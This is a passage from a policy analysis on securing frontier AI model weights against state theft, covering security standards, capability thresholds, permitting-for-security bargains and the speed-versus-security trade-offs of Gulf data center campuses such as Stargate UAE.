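These measures protect the government's own data better than they protect the models. A developer trains a model on a commercial campus before any agency installs a copy in a secure hall, so a spy could steal the weights from the campus without breaking into the agency's site. Government contracts can close this gap only if their requirements also cover the campus where the contractor trained the model.

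China and Britain have also put much of their effort into speed. Construction permits in China usually take three to six months, according to Anthropic, and the country added over 400 gigawatts of power in a year, while the United States added several dozen. IFP reports that the state-owned Bank of China committed $140 billion to data centers for companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Developers that publish their model weights also have less to protect after release. Britain classed data centers as critical national infrastructure in 2024, which gives operators more official help against attacks. In 2025 it announced AI Growth Zones with faster planning decisions and better access to power.

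### One rule for every developer

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all say they would welcome common action. Anthropic wants outside bodies to decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe, and to judge whether that case is good enough. It wants the standards to be similar across countries. OpenAI wants governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. A rule that made SL4 compulsory at a given capability would remove the reason Anthropic and Google DeepMind give for not promising it.

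Opponents object that an American rule does not slow China. This is a good argument against rules that hold back daily research for years, but a weaker one against rules for buildings, because finishing a campus late usually sets a developer back by much less than the length of the delay.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy California's frontier AI law and the European code of practice, and could do so without naming any attacker it means to keep out. A law that requires companies to describe their security gives the public some information, but a company can comply by listing what it already does. To change what developers build, lawmakers would have to specify which attackers must be kept out and send someone to test the defenses.

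Anthropic also suggests that countries and companies that join a credible safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their model weights, so each could use less protection. This would save a great deal if China joined. But a member could still steal in secret, and weaker protection would make the theft easier to commit and harder to notice. Members would be safer keeping their physical protections and relaxing only the rules for staff, which they can tighten again later.

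### Public money for shared research

Nevo and Brundage both want governments to help pay for research that every developer could use. IFP names two obstacles, cost and expertise. Companies spending $38 billion on each gigawatt arguably don't need a subsidy, but they can't buy the help of the intelligence agencies, so expertise is the better reason for public involvement.

Public funding could also lead companies to share their results. Anthropic's trial of extreme security may have produced the best existing estimate of how much such security slows research, but a company has little reason to give that estimate to its competitors. If the government had paid for the trial, it could have required Anthropic to share the results.

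Publishing everything would also help attackers. A sensible program would publish measurements, such as construction times and lost productivity, but give detailed designs only to vetted developers. Even then, a company with a free design for a secure hall may decide not to build it.

### A standard that rises with capability

Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks are already rough versions of a phased standard, in which stronger models require stronger protection. This keeps costs down while models are less dangerous and spares small developers the strictest requirements. It works well for security measures a company can change quickly, such as access rights.

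Building a protected hall takes longer than the warning a capability threshold gives. Google DeepMind says it may decide on specific security measures only once a model reaches the relevant level. If a developer started building a protected hall only when its model crossed the threshold, the model would spend at least a year somewhere less secure, even if construction went as fast as at Abilene. OpenAI had a smaller version of this problem at its own Critical threshold, when research waited while it worked out the new requirements.

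Companies may also find it hard to tell when a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize." Under the July revision, the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up the company's research but other obstacles keep overall progress flat. A thief might value such a model as highly as one that meets the threshold.

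Regulators could avoid much of this by using two triggers. The size of a planned campus would determine what the builder must include in the ground plan and shell, and a model's tested abilities would determine when the strict rules for staff and networks begin. Builders know a campus's size years ahead, and using it as a trigger doesn't require agreement on what counts as automated research. Some builders would pay for provisions they never use, but at the illustrative cost of $150 million for one hall in eight, that loss is acceptable on a gigawatt campus.

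### Faster permits in return for security

IFP's special compute zones would offer companies faster construction in return for protecting their campuses against state theft. IFP would have the government review federal land, appoint one official to coordinate the work and exempt some federal financing from lengthy environmental reviews. The government would also use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industrial supplies, to speed up permits and obtain scarce equipment. Anthropic asked for many of these benefits in 2025, so there is demand for them.

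The July 2025 order undercuts this bargain because it lets developers seek some of the same benefits, quicker permits and federal land, without strengthening security. The government could restore the security conditions for future projects, but companies would then compare the bargain with the 2025 terms, and some would see it as a new burden.

The fastest builders may not need the offer either, as xAI's reused factory and OpenAI's halls at Abilene suggest. Permits and public land matter more at 5 gigawatts, where a campus needs the output of several nuclear reactors. IFP suggests building on the sites of retiring coal plants, which already have power equipment. It counts 74 plants due to close by the end of 2029, with a combined capacity of 35 gigawatts. They average less than half a gigawatt each, so a single 5-gigawatt zone would need the capacity of about ten of them, or large new power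 plants.

Priority access to gas turbines may therefore be the best reward the government has left to offer. GE Vernova, the largest manufacturer, was reportedly sold out beyond 2030 when IFP wrote its proposal, and faster permits would not increase the supply. If the president used the Defense Production Act to move protected campuses to the front of the queue, they would get turbines that their competitors could not easily buy. But utilities and factories further back would wait longer, and their customers would bear part of the cost of protecting the model weights.

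## The Gulf campuses as a case of speed against security

A developer that can't get turbines or a grid connection in the United States can build abroad. Since 2025, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have offered American companies energy, money and quick approval. Until July 2026, every sale of advanced chips to either country needed the US government's approval, so the government had to decide how much exposure to foreign states it would accept in return for faster construction.

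### What the Gulf offers

During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest such project outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). At full capacity, it could use a quarter as much power as the UAE uses now (Zanon, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026). The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, is priced at $30 billion. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, leads the work with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners.

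Saudi Arabia's plans are less advanced. Its state-backed AI company, Humain, has talked of 600,000 NVIDIA chips and a site of about 500 megawatts with xAI as its first customer, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE's G42*.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that before the 2026 war with Iran, a large project in the UAE typically took about 22 months from approval to running chips, compared with 24 in the United States. One reason is that Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve AI sites first. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* emphasizes capacity more, since the Gulf has spare energy and capital while American data centers are reaching the limits of their grids. It forecast more than 6 gigawatts of data centers in the region by 2030. The UAE also promised to match its spending at home with investments in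 American AI infrastructure.

### Stargate UAE in December 2026

In *UAE–US AI Campus*, published December 8, Nagraj (2026) reports that G42 has finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts. *G42 completes major construction milestones at UAE-US AI Campus* (Gulf Daily News, 2026) also describes construction progress, but neither headline says chips are running.

The buildings took 19 months from the May 2025 launch. If the chips start by March 2027, the project will match the pre-war median of 22 months despite the war. It will still be slower than Abilene, which took 13 months.

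### Who could reach the weights

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan controls G42 and is also the UAE's national security adviser. The Emirati state therefore might not have to break into the campus, because a company close to it is already inside. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that hosting chips lets a government require foreign companies to work with local partners, enforce rules on where data stays and inspect operators more easily. All three are risks for a developer trying to protect its weights.

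A theft by the UAE would shorten the American lead over China only if the weights were then passed on to China, which is the larger fear. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* reports that G42 once held a stake in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. American intelligence agencies also learned in 2022 that G42 had allegedly given Huawei technology that China's military later used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. The UAE has since agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips.

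Sharing a data center with other companies is another risk. In colocation, several companies rent racks in one building and share its power, cooling and network connections. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, write that this model accounts for over 90 percent of public data centers and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. A tenant or repair technician who visits regularly could plant a listening device or swap a part for an altered one. Shah and Feldman worry most about Southeast Asia, where American and Chinese companies compete for scarce space and landlords rarely reveal who else is renting. A purpose-built campus can avoid the worst of these risks by giving each developer its own buildings.

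Building in the Gulf also puts a campus farther from American law enforcement. The FBI arrested an engineer nine days after OpenAI found the recorder in its conference room. In Abu Dhabi, the company would have to rely on the Emirati police, even if it suspected that the spy worked for the Emirati government.

All of this adds to the risk of theft that already exists at home.

### The conditions on chips, and the missing one on weights

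An early export license for a Microsoft site in the UAE restricted access by people from countries under American arms embargoes, including China, according to Verdict. In January 2025, the Biden administration went further with a rule on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. Shah and Feldman add that the rule limited where companies could store weights and said they had to keep them on separate servers from other companies' data. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

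The deals that month left most security terms open. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* asked who would have remote access, what the US government would learn about the chips' use and how it could punish violations. One proposal, "data embassies," would put data stored in the Gulf under American jurisdiction.

The first licenses, in October 2025, went only to American companies such as Oracle, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. In November, the U.S. government let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced NVIDIA chips, enough for a data center of about 100 megawatts. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not specify them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE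 Saudi Arabia* (2026), which supports building in the Gulf, recommends that the department publicize them.

G42 responded with a set of controls called the Regulated Technology Environment, which it says the Commerce Department approved. Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quotes an April 2026 US State Department statement describing it as already operational. G42 also plans to check each chip's location and track its use cryptographically, according to The Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. These measures are meant to keep chips from ending up in China or serving Chinese users. They do much less to protect model weights, which a thief can copy without moving any chips.

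In July 2026, the Commerce Department dropped the license requirement for many buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the military partnership with the UAE, Emirati support in the war with Iran and the country's commitment to preventing misuse of American technology. The rule, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), covers the Emirati government and armed forces, G42 and its unit Core42, and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. Because it approves buyers rather than buildings, it sets no standard for guards, walls or networks. The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027, unless they become American companies or the department renews the approvals. Saudi companies received no such exemption.

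Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), co-written by two of the Carnegie researchers, says G42 can now host frontier models without the security conditions on earlier shipments. The US government also has less information and less legal authority to help protect weights there. The article warned that the change removed limits on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in the UAE. In November, the Commerce Department issued a rule to close that gap for chips outside China, as Bresnick (2026) explains in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*.

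Developers can therefore keep frontier weights in the UAE. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, expects Stargate UAE to connect every Emirati agency and business to the world's most advanced models. If the campus runs those models on its own chips, it will hold copies of their weights.

### What the war changed

The war began in February 2026, and in March Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the site. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again.

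In September, Amazon's website still listed its cloud services in the region as disrupted, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. That was six months after the first strikes, three times as long as the UAE's head start in construction.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf became nineteen times as expensive, at $5 million for $100 million of coverage. Insuring all $30 billion of Stargate UAE at that rate would cost $1.5 billion, but insurers had lowered their limits and might not cover that much.

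The Carnegie model shows how the war could erase the UAE's advantage.

| Scenario | Construction delay | Rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment | Yearly war insurance, as share of capital spending | Value of a UAE site compared with an American one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Long war | 12 months | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

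Both war scenarios may understate insurance costs, since their rates are well below the 5 percent in the estimate. Construction of the first phase of Stargate UAE has gone better than either scenario implies.

The plan for the other 4 gigawatts is changing more. Six people told Reuters that officials were rethinking the project, and four of them expected a network of sites across the country instead of a single campus. G42 said the work was progressing as planned.

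### Missiles and spies call for different defenses

The strikes damaged buildings and interrupted services but did not give Iran a copy of any AI model. Some of the defenses Emirati officials are considering would also make theft harder, while one could make it easier. The last column of the table is a judgment based on how each measure works.

| Measure | Against missiles and drones | Against theft of weights |
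|---|---|---|
| Spreading the project over many sites | One strike does less damage | Harmful if each site holds a copy |
| Building underground or inside mountains | Strong protection | Useful: fewer ways in, and rock weakens stray signals |
| Interceptors and jamming equipment | Stops some attacks | Almost none |
| Blast-resistant concrete | Limits damage | Little without shielding and sealed openings |
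| Backup power and cooling | Keeps the site running | Indirect: less need to move models in an emergency |

The two aims conflict most over dispersal. The draft SL5 standard calls for all machines that handle protected weights to be in a single facility, whereas a planner worried about missiles wants several facilities. A developer could satisfy both by keeping its most valuable model in one buried hall and using other sites for less important models. Reuters reports that officials are considering a similar approach for data, which would put the most sensitive data, such as military data, in mountain sites.

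An attack could also help a spy indirectly, because repairs bring unfamiliar contractors and replacement parts into the damaged building while its owner wants it running again quickly.

### What a two-month advantage was worth

The UAE's 3.5 percent advantage before the war comes to about $350 million for a 100-megawatt site. In the same model, a two-month delay costs an American site roughly $90 million to $120 million, so speed explains only about a quarter to a third of the gap. Typical American projects would have to open nine months sooner to overtake the UAE, by the model's estimate. The two months alone might not have persuaded companies, which were probably drawn by the whole package of power, capital and official support.

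Even a small increase in the risk of theft could cancel that gain. In the earlier example, the developer has an 8-month lead, a quarter of which survives a theft. If a Gulf campus adds a third to the developer's computing power and opens two months before an American one would, the developer gains about two weeks of progress. But if keeping its best weights there raises the chance of theft from 50 to 55 percent, its expected lead is no larger than before.

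This comparison assumes that the developer could have built the same campus at home. If the United States had run out of available electricity, the Gulf site would give the developer computing capacity it could not otherwise have, and the gain would be much larger than two weeks. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations disagrees, writing that the July rule would slow construction in the United States and put the world's largest data centers in the UAE instead, according to MENA Startup Digest's *US Scraps AI Chip Export Curbs for UAE, Supercharging G42's Gigawatt-Scale Ambitions*. He is right if chips are scarcer than electricity, because every chip sent to Abu Dhabi would then be unavailable to an American campus. If electricity is scarcer, the Gulf sites mostly add to total computing capacity.

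Speed and security were not the only considerations. Just Security notes that the November 2025 approvals came after Sheikh Tahnoun had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy. The approvals are therefore poor evidence that the US government found the security risk acceptable on its merits.

### Whether China would have supplied the Gulf instead

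Defenders of the deals reply that refusing would have sent the Gulf's money to China. A Washington Examiner commentary argued that the agreements spread American chips and software at the expense of Huawei, whose contracts in the region had stalled. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* describes a related hope that conditional access to American chips could draw the UAE and other undecided "swing states" away from Chinese technology. The UAE's promise to cut its AI ties with China is some evidence that this can work.

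But China had few AI chips to sell. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it made 1 to 4 percent as many as the United States in 2025, and expect 1 to 2 percent in 2026. Bresnick writes that Chinese manufacturers can't meet demand at home. If the United States had refused to sell chips to the Gulf states, they would probably have had to wait some years for them, although the refusal might have pushed the UAE closer to China in other areas and led it to buy from Huawei later.

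American chips don't guarantee that customers will use American models either. American-owned data centers abroad rent capacity to companies that run Chinese models, and at least 16 providers based outside China offer DeepSeek's latest model.

The defenders' argument also concerns chips, and the government could regulate weights separately. Washington could let the Gulf buy unlimited chips and still require developers to keep unreleased models in the United States. The campuses would then serve customers with models already on sale, which lose much of their value to a thief within months. G42's approval expires in April, which gives the government a chance to add conditions for G42. But OpenAI and xAI hold approvals with no end date, so a rule on weights would have to bind the developers directly.
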